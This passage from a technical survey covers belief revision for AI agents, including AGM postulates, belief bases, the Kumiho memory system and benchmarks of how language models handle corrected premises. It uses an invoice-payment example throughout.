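Strict checking of this kind can stop useful work. In an early trial with five models and 40 incidents, He and Yu's checks let no unsafe changes through, but they blocked the repair in all 19 incidents that needed one. The later design lets models correct badly formed proofs and request read-only checks.

Disjoint roots are not enough to establish independence. A root is only the earliest source in the record, and the registry and the banks may both have copied Harlow's details from the same form. Digital signatures don't solve this, because they show who sent a message but not where the sender got the information. Sources with no common origin can also fail for the same reason, for example if a fraudster opens a bank account in Harlow's name and then submits it to the registry. As He and Yu state, separate failure domains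 do not prove that faults are statistically independent.

Discarding conflicting evidence can also create dependence. If someone tosses two fair coins together many times and keeps only the tosses on which the coins match, the remaining results are perfectly correlated. Similarly, if an agent drops every source that disagrees with the registry, the remaining sources will all agree, but their agreement will be little evidence that the registry is correct.

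Agreement between models is weak evidence because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If N models make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. This equivalent number falls towards one in He and Yu's mathematical model of a debate, where participants move towards one another's views. Their system therefore never counts agreeing models as separate support.

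The test can also be too strict. The agent used the account number from Harlow's invoice in both the registry query and the name check. If the record lists the invoice as a source of both replies, the replies fail the test, even though two organisations checked the number separately. An overseer can treat a shared root as a reason to look for double counting, but should not multiply likelihood ratios just because two items have different roots.

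### Generated text that returns as a source

When an agent's own output comes back to it, the output can look like corroboration. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, studied this by having four models write short articles about 12 factual claims over five rounds. In every round, the models received six items with a false version of the claim and two with the correct version. From the third round on, one group also received two articles that models had written in the previous round, while the other group received outside material instead. GLM, one of the four models, then classified the articles, 96 from each group in the final round.

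| Articles in the final round | With outside material | With generated articles |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contain it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorse it | 22 | 14 |
| Adopt the correct version | 25 | 22 |

Returning the generated articles raised the share of articles containing the false claim by 7.3 percentage points but lowered the share endorsing it by 8.3 points. The writers more often attributed the claim to others. Qwen, another of the writers, also classified these articles and found changes in the same directions. Almost all of the increase came from one writer, Kimi-K2.6, which went from including the claim in 17 of 24 articles to including it in 23. The other three models together had little room to rise because they started at 68 of 72 articles, and they rose to 69.

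These results do not show that models grow more confident when they reread their own text. But a cautious report can still cause problems later, because memory systems like those Kwon tested may store it as a plain fact.

The articles also include a case where copies could be mistaken for independent sources. One article, about a NASA briefing in Washington, reported that "most community posts place the event in Houston". This was accurate, but the six posts naming Houston were all copies of a single altered excerpt, so as evidence they count as only one source.

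In a second experiment, Liu replaced the false detail in returned articles with a vague phrase. The number of new articles that contained the false claim without rejecting it went from 35 to 36 of 48 in one run and stayed at 36 in another. The edit changed fewer than half of the returned articles, which limits what we can conclude from the test. But the writers were still receiving the false version from outside, and in the NASA case a model put "Houston" back in. Cleaning up an agent's own notes may therefore achieve little while the original source is still available.

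If the runtime records the sources of each generated article, the article inherits their assumptions and adds no support of its own. Liu similarly suggests that search systems record which texts derive from which, so that several rewrites of one account don't count as several accounts. Few pages on the open web come with such a record, so an agent that finds a rewritten article will log it as a new root source, and the article will pass the test for independence.

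## What rational belief change requires

A truth maintenance system withdraws any belief that its recorded justifications no longer support. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson instead wrote down conditions that any rational change of belief should meet, whatever mechanism produces it. Their theory, known as AGM after their initials, is still the dominant one in the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). But an agent could meet all of these conditions and still pay Harlow's invoice after the registry's correction.

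### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains every sentence that follows logically from its members. If Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of a set X, then K = Cn(K). Because no real agent draws every consequence of its beliefs, the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading a belief set as what the agent is committed to believing.

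There are three ways to change a belief set:

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p and adds nothing.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and gives up whatever conflicts with it.

Only expansion has a single correct result. An agent that has to give up "p and q" could drop p, drop q or drop both. For the other two operations, AGM therefore sets out postulates that limit the acceptable results. Contraction has six basic ones:

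| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result is again a belief set |
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K ÷ p | The agent no longer believes p, unless p is a logical truth |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | The agent gains no beliefs |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | If the agent did not believe p, nothing changes |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ÷ p = K ÷ q | Equivalent wordings of p give the same result |
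| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Adding p back restores every lost belief |

Revision also has six:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result is again a belief set |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent accepts the new information |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent gains only what follows from p and its old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p conflicts with nothing, the agent gives up nothing |
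| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | New information does not leave a contradiction behind |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Equivalent wordings of p give the same result |

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two operations:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept p, the agent first gives up its belief in the opposite and then adds p. When the registry's operator writes that the entry for account 7731 was wrong, the agent gives up A1 (the registry is right) and then adds the denial of A1.

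### The trouble with recovery

Recovery is the most disputed of these postulates. In a counterexample from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. They find out that the book is a historical novel and stop believing that she had a child. Later, a reliable source tells them that she did have a child. Recovery requires them to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although their only source for either was the novel.

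This happens because a belief set contains everything its beliefs imply. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a son is also committed to "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". That conditional does not imply that she had a child, and every contraction that meets the six postulates keeps it when removing "Cleopatra had a child". Adding that belief back then restores the belief that she had a son.

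A payment agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the faulty registry entry was its only evidence that Harlow had a bank account, and the agent gives up that belief along with I1 (account 7731 is Harlow's). A letter then arrives that mentions Harlow's bank account but not its number. Under Recovery, the agent would believe again that account 7731 is Harlow's.

Recovery is useful in practice because without it an agent may be unable to undo a contraction (Nebel, 1989, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Belief Revision*). An agent with a complete log can undo one without recovery by reloading an earlier state of its memory.

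### Why a belief set may keep the approval

An agent's belief set consists of everything that follows from I1, I2 (the goods arrived) and a rule R, which says that if I1 and I2 are true, so is I3 (the invoice may be paid). If the agent then has to give up I1, it is not logically required to give up I3 as well, because I3 does not imply I1.

AGM builds contractions out of remainders. A remainder is a part of K that does not imply I1 but would if any other belief in K were added. If I1, I2 and I3 are the only elementary statements, there are four remainders, one for each combination of truth values that I2 and I3 could have if I1 were false. Each contains all the beliefs in K that would still be true in that case.

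| If I1 is false and | I2 | I3 | "If I3, then I1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2 and I3 are true | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| only I2 is true | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| only I3 is true | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| neither is true | Lost | Lost | Kept |

All four keep R, which is true whenever I1 is false. A selection function picks one or more remainders, and the agent keeps the beliefs that appear in every remainder picked. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a contraction meets the six postulates exactly when some selection function produces it.

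The postulates therefore allow any choice from the table. An agent that picks the first row gives up I1 but still believes that it may pay the invoice. An agent that picks the second row does what an overseer would want. An agent that picks all four rows gives up I2 as well as I1 and has to check the delivery again. Nebel shows that an agent that always picks every remainder meets all the AGM postulates for contraction. But when new information contradicts one of its beliefs, revision leaves it with only that information and its consequences.

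Asking the agent to change as little as possible doesn't determine which remainder to choose either, since no remainder contains another. The first row keeps the approval of the payment. The second gives up the approval but keeps "if the invoice may be paid, then the account is Harlow's", which the first row loses.

### Basic and derived statements

A belief base avoids the choice. It contains only the statements that the agent holds in their own right, and the agent's other beliefs must follow from them. Suppose the base is {I1, I2, R} and the agent has to give up I1. The unique largest subset that does not imply I1 is {I2, R}, so the agent keeps I2 and drops I3, which does not follow from I2 and R.

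In a similar example from Nebel, an engineer believes that a device works and that if it works, its output is 5 volts. On learning that the device is broken, the engineer should stop believing that the output is 5 volts. Contracting the base removes this belief, but the belief is likely to remain in a closed belief set because it does not contradict the fault.

Base contraction also avoids the Cleopatra problem. If the base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", a reader who gives up "she had a child" must also give up both, and the conditional that would have restored them was never in the base.

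In place of Recovery, contraction of a base B has a postulate called Relevance:

Suppose an agent revises its set of beliefs B to give up p, leaving the set B ÷ p. If it also drops a belief q, there must be a set B′ that contains all of B ÷ p, contains only beliefs from B, and does not logically imply p, but does imply p once q is added.

When the agent withdraws a statement p, it may drop a basic statement q only if q, together with other statements in the base, helps to imply p. The agent must therefore keep I2 when it withdraws I1, because I2 does not help to imply I1.

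The result depends on which statements the agent treats as basic. The three memories below commit the agent to exactly the same beliefs, but they respond differently when it withdraws I1:

| Contents of the memory | What remains without I1 |
|---|---|
| I1, I2 and the rule R | I2 and R, so the approval goes |
| I1, I2 and I3 as separate entries | I2 and I3, so the approval stays |
| One entry: "I1 and I2 and I3" | Nothing, so the delivery check is lost too |

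The second memory resembles what many agents have after compaction, when a summary lists conclusions next to facts as if none depended on the others. The third resembles the line "Harlow invoice approved, account verified, goods received" if the memory system can only keep or delete the whole line, so that removing one claim also loses the other two. Nebel calls that kind of loss implausible and considers choosing the right form for the premises a central task, to be done before revision begins.

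Nebel also proved that a belief set can match a base if the selection function selects the remainders that preserve the most of the base. This result holds for a version of base contraction that adds a clause to restore Recovery. In the payment example, the function would select the first two rows of the table of remainders, since both keep I2 and R. Their intersection contains I2 but not I3. A system therefore needs the distinction between basic and derived statements, but can store it in either the base or the selection function.

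### Do beliefs need reasons?

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent needs to distinguish what it observed from what it inferred. On the foundations view, an agent should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. On the coherence view, an agent may keep any belief that fits with its other beliefs, wherever that belief came from, and should change its beliefs as little as possible.

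Truth maintenance systems are the standard example of the foundations view, and AGM is the standard example of the coherence view. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating belief sets as a model of coherence. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France is also committed to "Paris or Rome is the capital of France", but few coherentists would claim that the second belief helps to justify anything.

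Gilbert Harman defended the coherence view in 1986 partly by citing psychology experiments, which had shown that people rarely remember their reasons for a belief and often keep it after the original evidence has been discredited. He concluded that people do not keep track of how their beliefs justify one another. He also held that people are entitled to keep believing something until they have a special reason to stop.

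Gärdenfors added in 1990 that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs" (quoted in Doyle, 1992, *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*). He thought the benefit was small because people seldom have to withdraw a justification.

Doyle replied that a useful reasoning program need not work as people do, and that people might prefer one that reasons better than they do. This seems right for agents. A company can store an agent's reasons outside the model, where they don't take up anyone's attention, and overseers need those reasons most, since they never held the beliefs themselves.

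Harman's principle also fits into a truth maintenance system. As Doyle shows, it is enough to give each belief an extra default justification, which for I1 would be:

```
{} | {"someone has directly challenged I1"}  →  I1
```

This shows a drawback of the principle. The operator challenges the registry entry but doesn't mention who owns the account. Unless the message is treated as a direct challenge to I1, the agent keeps I1 by default and pays.

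Doyle objected that Gärdenfors had not compared how much work the two approaches take. AGM also needs extra information to guide the choice among remainders. Gärdenfors proposed ordering sentences by epistemic entrenchment, so that the agent gives up the less entrenched of two beliefs first. If this ordering is to reflect the agent's reasons, it has to change whenever the reasons do, and updating it would then take about as much work as updating the reasons themselves.

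Gärdenfors hoped that the ordering would make recorded reasons unnecessary. In his example, someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar wears his hat when it rains, and so believes that Oscar is wearing his hat. If they give up the rain, the fate of the hat depends on how they rank two sentences:

- It is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat.
- It is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat.

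If rain is Oscar's only reason to wear a hat, the first sentence ranks higher and he gives up the belief about the hat. Similarly, the agent gives up I3 along with I1 if it ranks "the account is Harlow's or the invoice may not be paid" above "the account is Harlow's or the invoice may be paid". The ordering can produce the right result, but few overseers could check a payment by reading a ranking of such sentences.

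The ordering also handles multiple supports poorly. Gärdenfors discussed Wolfgang Spohn's definition, under which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first always removes the second. Doyle points out that this works only when a belief has a single reason. If both the registry and the name check support I1, giving up either leaves I1 in place. By Spohn's definition, neither is then a reason for I1, so an overseer who asked why the agent trusted the account would get no answer.

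Del Val (1994), in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, a question that neither Gärdenfors nor Doyle had settled. The equivalence leaves practical questions open, including which form takes less work to update and which is easier for people to supply and read. Doyle had argued that new information usually arrives as an inference, which a program can record directly as a justification, whereas an ordering may need rearranging in many places. Justifications also help oversight, because a person can read "I3 because of I1 and I2" and disagree with it.

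### Information that attacks a step of reasoning

In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies reject the method of stating postulates for sets of beliefs. They argue that how an agent should change its beliefs depends on its arguments for those beliefs, which a belief set leaves out.

Their main evidence is the undercutting defeater, which is information that removes a premise's support for a conclusion without contradicting the conclusion. For example, someone sees an object that looks red and concludes that it is red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The object may still be red, since red things also look red under a red lamp, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

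This is a counterexample to Vacuity for revision. "A red lamp is shining on the object" is consistent with "the object is red", so an agent that follows Vacuity will add the first and keep the second. The operator's message raises the same problem if the agent never stored A1. "The registry's entry was unreliable" does not contradict "the account is Harlow's", so the agent would accept the message and keep I1. A defender of AGM could answer that A1 should have been among the agent's beliefs, and that the message would then contradict it. But language models often leave such assumptions unstated, and even if A1 were in the belief set, the other postulates would allow the agent to keep I1.

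Pollock and Gillies also argue that an agent has to add a proposition together with an argument for it, because different arguments for the same claim have different effects on its other beliefs. For instance, if the agent accepts I1 because of a letter from the bank, a later correction to the registry should not affect that belief.

Rejected conclusions can matter as well. In another of their examples, Smith and Jones are equally trustworthy, and each calls the other a liar. A listener should believe neither accusation. If Smith then says that it is raining, the listener should not believe that either, because Jones's accusation against him is unresolved. An agent whose memory stored only accepted beliefs would have no record of the accusation and would believe Smith about the rain. The same could happen if the bank and the registry each reported that the other's records were unreliable.

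Pollock and Gillies propose replacing the belief set with a graph of all the agent's arguments and the conflicts between them. Their program OSCAR uses this graph to work out what to believe. The graph resembles a dependency record, but it also includes a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of each kind of inference. A language model's steps do not come with reliable strength numbers, so a designer might do better to record the conflicts and leave out the strengths.

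### Corrections and changes in the world

New information may show that the agent was wrong or that the world has changed. Researchers usually call the first case revision and the second update, and the two need different treatment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If someone tells the agent that there is a book on the table, it should conclude that there is no magazine. If the agent instead learns that someone has since put a book there, it should not conclude this, because the magazine may already have been there.

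In 1992, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proposed attaching a time to each sentence. The agent starts with "either the book or the magazine, but not both, is on the table at time 1". Revision adds "the book is on the table at time 1", which rules out the magazine at that time. Update adds "the book is on the table at time 2", which implies nothing about the magazine.

The difference matters for payments already made. Suppose the agent paid Harlow through account 7731 in March and receives a message about the account in May. If the message says the registry entry was always wrong, the March payment may have gone to a stranger, and someone should try to recover it. If it says Harlow closed the account in April, the March payment was fine and only future payments need a new account number. An agent that just replaces "the account is Harlow's" with "the account is not Harlow's" will treat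 both cases alike.

### Which postulates an agent's memory should meet

An agent's finite memory cannot satisfy Closure, because a belief set is infinite. Almeida and Casals add that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They also say that the theory gives little guidance on where an agent's preferences among its beliefs should come from. They consider the theory of belief bases mature enough for use in real agents.

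Success for revision is the most dangerous postulate for an agent that reads email and web pages, because it would make the agent believe whatever it read last. Pollock and Gillies use the example of someone who sees pink elephants but knows they are hallucinating, and who should not come to believe in the elephants. Several alternatives let an agent turn new information down:

- In credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts a sentence only if it belongs to a set of credible ones, and otherwise changes nothing.
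- In screened revision, which Makinson proposed, the agent rejects anything that conflicts with a protected core of beliefs.
- In selective revision, the agent may accept only part of the message.

Selective revision helps limit the harm from a common form of fraud. Suppose the operator's message also gave 9902 as Harlow's correct account. The agent could accept that the old entry is in doubt but not accept the new account until it has checked with Harlow. Someone who forged the message could then delay the payment but not redirect it.

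Distinguishing events from claims allows a compromise. The runtime should always record that a message arrived and what it contained, so Success holds for observations. Believing the message requires an inference that depends on assumptions about the sender, and the agent should be free to reject that inference.

Contraction needs a similar exception. Suppose I1 follows from O1 (the registry's reply), A1 and a rule that connects them. An agent that gives up I1 must then drop at least one of the three. In what logicians call shielded contraction, some statements cannot be withdrawn, and event records such as O1 are natural candidates for this protection. If O1 is protected, the agent has to choose only between A1 and the rule.

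When the bank and the registry disagree, the agent also has to choose which source to give up. It could prefer the more recent, more specific or more authoritative source, but these criteria can conflict. Doyle compares combining them to combining votes, and Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining votes meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

Requiring consistency may be too strict while such a conflict is unresolved. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the only inconsistent belief set is the one that contains every statement, and an agent that reached it would have lost all its information. With an inconsistent belief base, the agent can still identify which statements conflict, so it can keep both claims, as in de Kleer's system, while the runtime blocks any action that depends on either.

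The basic postulates also cover only a single change, whereas an agent may change its memory hundreds of times. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997 for repeated revision. One of them is:

If q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q

If the agent accepts p and later learns something that rules p out, it should end up as though it had never accepted p. For example, if the operator withdraws the correction, the agent should return to its original beliefs, including the approval. A truth maintenance system already does this, because it keeps the justifications of withdrawn conclusions.

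### Kumiho, a memory system with proofs

Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, describes a memory system called Kumiho and gives proofs that it meets several of these postulates. Kumiho stores each memory as an item with a series of versions that nobody can edit. A movable tag marks the current version, and the agent's belief base consists of the contents of all tagged versions.

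To revise a belief, Kumiho writes a new version and moves the tag to it. To withdraw a belief, it removes the tag from every version that contains the belief, or hides the whole item from the agent's searches. Overseers can still read the old versions and look up what the agent believed on a given date.

Park claims that Kumiho satisfies five of the six revision postulates, all but Closure, in a form suited to belief bases. Park also claims that it satisfies Relevance and Core-Retainment, a weaker related postulate. Kumiho violates Recovery by design, so adding a belief back does not restore the others that were removed with it. An operator can instead move the tag back to the earlier version, and the history will show that someone did so. Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's test scenarios for the claimed postulates.

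The proofs establish less than this suggests. They assume that each stored belief is an independent atom, so no two different entries can contradict each other, and the proof of Consistency relies on this. In Park's main example, a user who preferred warm colours now prefers cool ones, and Kumiho replaces the old entry. This is sensible, but under the proofs' assumption the two entries don't contradict each other, so Vacuity requires the agent to keep both. The replacement therefore violates Vacuity, which Park claims to have proved. A rule that each item can have only one current value would remove the violation, but the proof of Consistency would then need a different argument.

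For the same reason, Kumiho would count "the account is Harlow's" and "the account belongs to a private customer" as consistent if it stored them as separate items. Park leaves it to the agent to notice such conflicts. The proofs also don't cover the case of one belief stored under two names, because they apply only after the agent has turned ordinary language into entries.

The proof of Relevance fails when a version contains more than one belief. If "account verified" and "goods received" share a version, withdrawing "account verified" also removes "goods received". Relevance permits this only if "goods received" helps to imply "account verified", which it does not. Park concedes that restoring "goods received" would not bring back "account verified", but argues that the two beliefs are sufficiently connected because they are stored in the same version. The problem disappears if each version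 contains a single belief, which Kumiho allows but does not require.

Kumiho also does not withdraw conclusions automatically. In the colour example, the agent chose an earth-tone palette because the user liked warm colours, and the memory records that dependence. When the preference changes, a search can find the palette and list it for review, but the palette remains a current belief until the agent decides otherwise. Likewise, I3 would remain in the base after Kumiho removed I1. In effect, Kumiho treats every stored conclusion as basic, like the memory above that held I1, I2 and I3 as separate entries.

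The user's new preference is also an update rather than a correction, because the old palette was right when the agent chose it. Kumiho's history records when the agent held a belief, but not when the belief was true. An overseer would need to know when it was true to decide whether earlier work has to be redone.

A designer could make Kumiho hide every conclusion that depends on a withdrawn belief, but this would sometimes hide conclusions that other premises still support. Kumiho's dependency links, like PROV's derivations, do not show whether a conclusion needs all of its premises or only one of them.

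## Whether models withdraw conclusions within a conversation

Kumiho leaves the agent to decide what happens to a conclusion when one of its premises changes. This decision should be easiest when everything relevant is still in the prompt, because nothing has been lost to compaction and the model doesn't have to search stored memory. When the registry's operator writes that the entry for account 7731 was wrong, the model can read that message alongside the registry's original reply and its own earlier conclusions.

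### The effect of a corrected statement

In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) tested nine open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters on 200 short corrections. One reads "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Each model then had to continue the sentence "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding compared the probabilities it gave to the two days. In a control version, the first sentence was "The dinner is on Thursday". The model had then seen the word "Thursday" just as often, but never as the day of the meeting. The pull of the old value is the difference between the two versions:

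pull = ln(P(Thursday) / P(Monday)) with the correction − ln(P(Thursday) / P(Monday)) in the control

The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In eight of the nine models the pull was between 0.6 and 2.3 nats, so the odds of the old value were roughly 2 to 10 times as high as in the control. The ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved away from the old value by 2.2 nats.

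A pull of this size need not change the answer. If a model favoured Monday by 1,000 to 1 in the control, a pull of 2.3 nats would still leave it ahead by 100 to 1. The pull shows only that models lean towards a corrected value more than they otherwise would, although Ding writes that eight of the nine "still prefer" it. The effect is most likely to matter when a decision is close.

Ding also traced how the old value reached the answer. A language model computes an internal representation of each word it reads, and uses a mechanism called attention to retrieve information from these representations when processing later text. A correction affects what the model computes afterwards, but doesn't change the representation of the old statement. Ding blocked attention between chosen parts of the text. In six models, the answer was still pulled toward the old value when it could not attend to the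 old statement, but not when nothing after the statement could attend to it. This showed that the old value had reached the answer through the text in between, including the correction. In the other three models, which include the two largest, the answer drew on the old statement directly.

Ding concludes that adding a correction works less well than removing the corrected text. A warning label may not be enough either. When Ding replaced the representation of the old statement with one computed after the word "Mistake:", most of the statement's influence remained. To stop the model from relying on the registry's reply, a runtime should therefore remove the reply from the prompt and keep it only in the log.

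Interpretations can persist in the same way. The sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" seems to say that the man hunted the deer, until "ran" rules this out. After reading such sentences, 21 of 22 models were measurably more inclined to misread a new sentence in the same way. The effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the man did hunt the deer.

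### Taking back an answer

An agent may also have to notice its own mistake without anyone pointing it out. Yang and Jia (2025) studied this in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and kept only the wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong. For example, they kept "Hillary Clinton" only if the model gave a different birthplace when asked separately where Clinton was born. They then let the model continue writing from its wrong answer.

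The models took back 1.5% to 25.8% of these answers, depending on the model and the set of questions. When they took an answer back, they were right to do so 77 to 99% of the time.

To find out why the models so rarely took back wrong answers, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in other sets of questions. They call the probe's output the model's internal belief. It measures how strongly the model's internal state marks an answer as correct at that moment, which can differ from the model's reply when asked. The probe was poor at predicting whether the models' own answers were correct, but much better at predicting whether the models would take them back. While answering, the models mostly represented their wrong answers internally as correct, even though they had the information needed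 to reject them.

Yang and Jia then changed the internal belief directly, by shifting the model's internal state at the last word of its answer. After a shift towards "incorrect", the models took back more than 70% of all answers, in test sets that included correct ones, and after a shift towards "correct" they took back almost none. Part of the effect came from the models writing more. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 normally stopped right after its answer 74% of the time. After the shift towards "incorrect", it almost never did, and it tended to add facts, such as the person's birthplace, that exposed the mistake.

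An agent could therefore approve Harlow's invoice and be able to explain that the registry entry is invalid, yet still not connect the two. A runtime can make the connection more likely by sending the agent a separate question, such as "Does the check on account 7731 still hold?" The low rates may not apply to models that reason at length before they answer. Yang and Jia excluded such models because they often correct themselves while reasoning.

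### Dropping some conclusions and keeping others

If A1 (the registry is right) turns out to be false, the agent has to drop I1 (the account is Harlow's) and keep I2 (the goods arrived). *Belief Revision* (2024), by Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, introduced Belief-R, a dataset that was an early test of both abilities. The model draws a conclusion from some premises, receives another premise and has to decide whether the conclusion still stands. The right response is sometimes to revise the conclusion and sometimes to keep it, so a model can't do well by always revising.

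*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) used the same pattern with the smallest possible edits to the premises. Qwen3-1.7B answered 66.7% of the initial questions correctly but only 46.7% after the edit, and it kept its old answer in 60% of the cases where the answer should have changed. The test used 30 cases and a small model, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

*AGM-Bench* tested seven larger models on 2,400 artificial scenarios based on the AGM postulates. The models nearly always accepted new information and avoided contradictions, but they often changed more beliefs than they needed to. After several revisions in a row, they kept retracted information and dropped beliefs that the revisions had not affected. Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on a single revision but deteriorated faster over several.

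Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) included newer models in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* In one task, a model must list every rule that fits the evidence so far. Suppose the candidate rules are "the numbers ascend", "their sum is over 10" and "they span at most 5". If the model learns that 1, 2, 3 satisfies the hidden rule, it should drop the rule about the sum. If it is then told that this was a mistake and 1, 2, 3 does not satisfy the hidden rule, it should bring back the rule about the sum and drop the other two. In a second task, the model uses instrument readings to find faults in an electrical circuit.

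In a pilot study with irrelevant remarks mixed into the evidence, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus made errors in 20.0 to 46.7% of the examples. Only the main experiments, which used smaller models, tested corrections separately. Qwen3.5-9B failed to update correctly on 60.0% of the corrections about rules and 62.7% of those about circuits. When the new evidence changed nothing, it still failed to keep its list stable in 47.0% and 43.2% of cases, respectively. These rates are strict because Xu and colleagues ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if the model made a single error.

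Failures to update became more common as the gap between the faulty evidence and its correction grew. Instructions to track the evidence and restore rules after a correction did not help Qwen3.5-9B, whose failure rate on rules rose to 69.0%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct lists lowered the rate on rules to 8.0%. In a version trained only on circuits, the rate fell to 15.9% on circuits and was 34.0% on rules, so some of the improvement carried over to a task it had not been trained on.

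Models also stop accepting true statements for no good reason. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open models by putting 100 statements about invented things before a true one. For example, they put statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" before a question about the Indian city of Surat. The models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Well-known fiction generally had a weaker effect than unfamiliar inventions. An overseer therefore can't assume that an agent dropped a conclusion because a premise failed.

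### Edited premises and replaced facts

Two benchmarks test longer series of changes. In *ReviseQA*, Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona (2025) give a model facts and rules and ask whether a conclusion follows. They then add or remove facts and rules in seven successive edits, asking again after each one. The usual score, accuracy@k, is the share of scenarios in which the model answers correctly after every one of the first k edits. About two thirds of the edits remove a premise that the conclusion depends on.

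In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) describe FactConsolidation, a test of replaced facts in their MemoryAgentBench. They paired each true fact with a rewritten version that contradicts it, and joined many pairs into texts of 6,000 to 262,000 tokens. The rewritten version always comes later, and the instructions tell the model to prefer later information. Single-hop questions ask for one fact, such as the country where someone created a tool. Multi-hop questions combine several, such as where a person's spouse died. Because the rewritten version is false in the real world, a model has to set aside what it learned in training as well as the earlier text.

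ReviseQA is closer to the payment example than FactConsolidation is, because its conclusions depend on premises that change. FactConsolidation mostly tests whether a model uses the current value of a fact, so a model could do well on it and still keep I3 (the invoice may be paid) after I1 has been removed.

### Grounded Continuation: eight operations and a record

*Grounded Continuation* uses both benchmarks to test a system that records, outside the model that answers, what each claim depends on and whether it still stands. A language model called the Interpreter translates each utterance into one or more of eight operations, which ordinary software then applies to the record.

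| Operation | Main effect on the record | Example from the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Adds a claim that rests on nothing else | "The registry lists 7731 as Harlow's." |
| Hypothesize | Adds a claim with the claims it rests on | "So the account is Harlow's." |
| Support | Adds evidence to what a claim rests on | "The name check matches too." |
| Undermine | Marks an active claim as weakened | "The registry is often out of date." |
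| Revise | Marks a claim as abandoned | "The registry entry was wrong." |
| Expand awareness | Adds a possibility nobody had considered | "There is also a Harlow Catering." |
| Resolve | Marks a claim as settled | "Agreed, we can pay the invoice." |
| Question | Adds an open question | "Has anyone asked the bank?" |

A claim is in good standing if its label is "active" or "resolved". Let S be the set of all such claims, and let Dep(x) be the claims that x directly rests on. Dep\*(x) contains x itself and every claim that the software can reach from x by following these links. A new statement that corresponds to claim x in the record is grounded if

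Dep\*(x) ⊆ S

The claim and everything it rests on must be in good standing. A statement that matches no claim in the record is ungrounded.

The affected set answers the reverse question, which claims rest on a given premise b:

Affected\*(b) = all claims from which a chain of one or more links leads to b

In the payment example, the operator's message marks A1 as abandoned. I3 depends on I1, which depends on A1, so a statement that the invoice may be paid is now ungrounded. Affected\*(A1) contains I1 and I3 but not I2. The software reports that I1 and I3 depend on a failed premise, but it does not relabel them, as Doyle's system would. The model or a person decides what to do next.

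The check treats everything a claim rests on as necessary, so extra evidence makes a claim easier to defeat. If the name check also supports I1, Support adds it to the same set as the registry's reply, and I1 becomes ungrounded when either source fails. A designer could store I1 twice, once for each source, but would then also need two versions of I3.

The definition has two other gaps. An active claim recorded without premises satisfies it, so I1 would stay active after the operator's message if the Interpreter had failed to link it to A1. Two active claims that rest only on each other also satisfy it, although Doyle's requirement of well-founded support would exclude them.

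### Results with ready-made updates

The main experiments compared three ways of answering. The model worked from the raw text alone, from statements that a search program retrieved because their words best matched the question, or from the relevant current statements in the record. The software built this record from the benchmarks' structured list of changes, so the results show how well the model can do with a correct record. Each cell gives the percentage correct for the model alone, with retrieval and with the record.

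| Model | ReviseQA, all seven edits | FactConsolidation, single-hop | FactConsolidation, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
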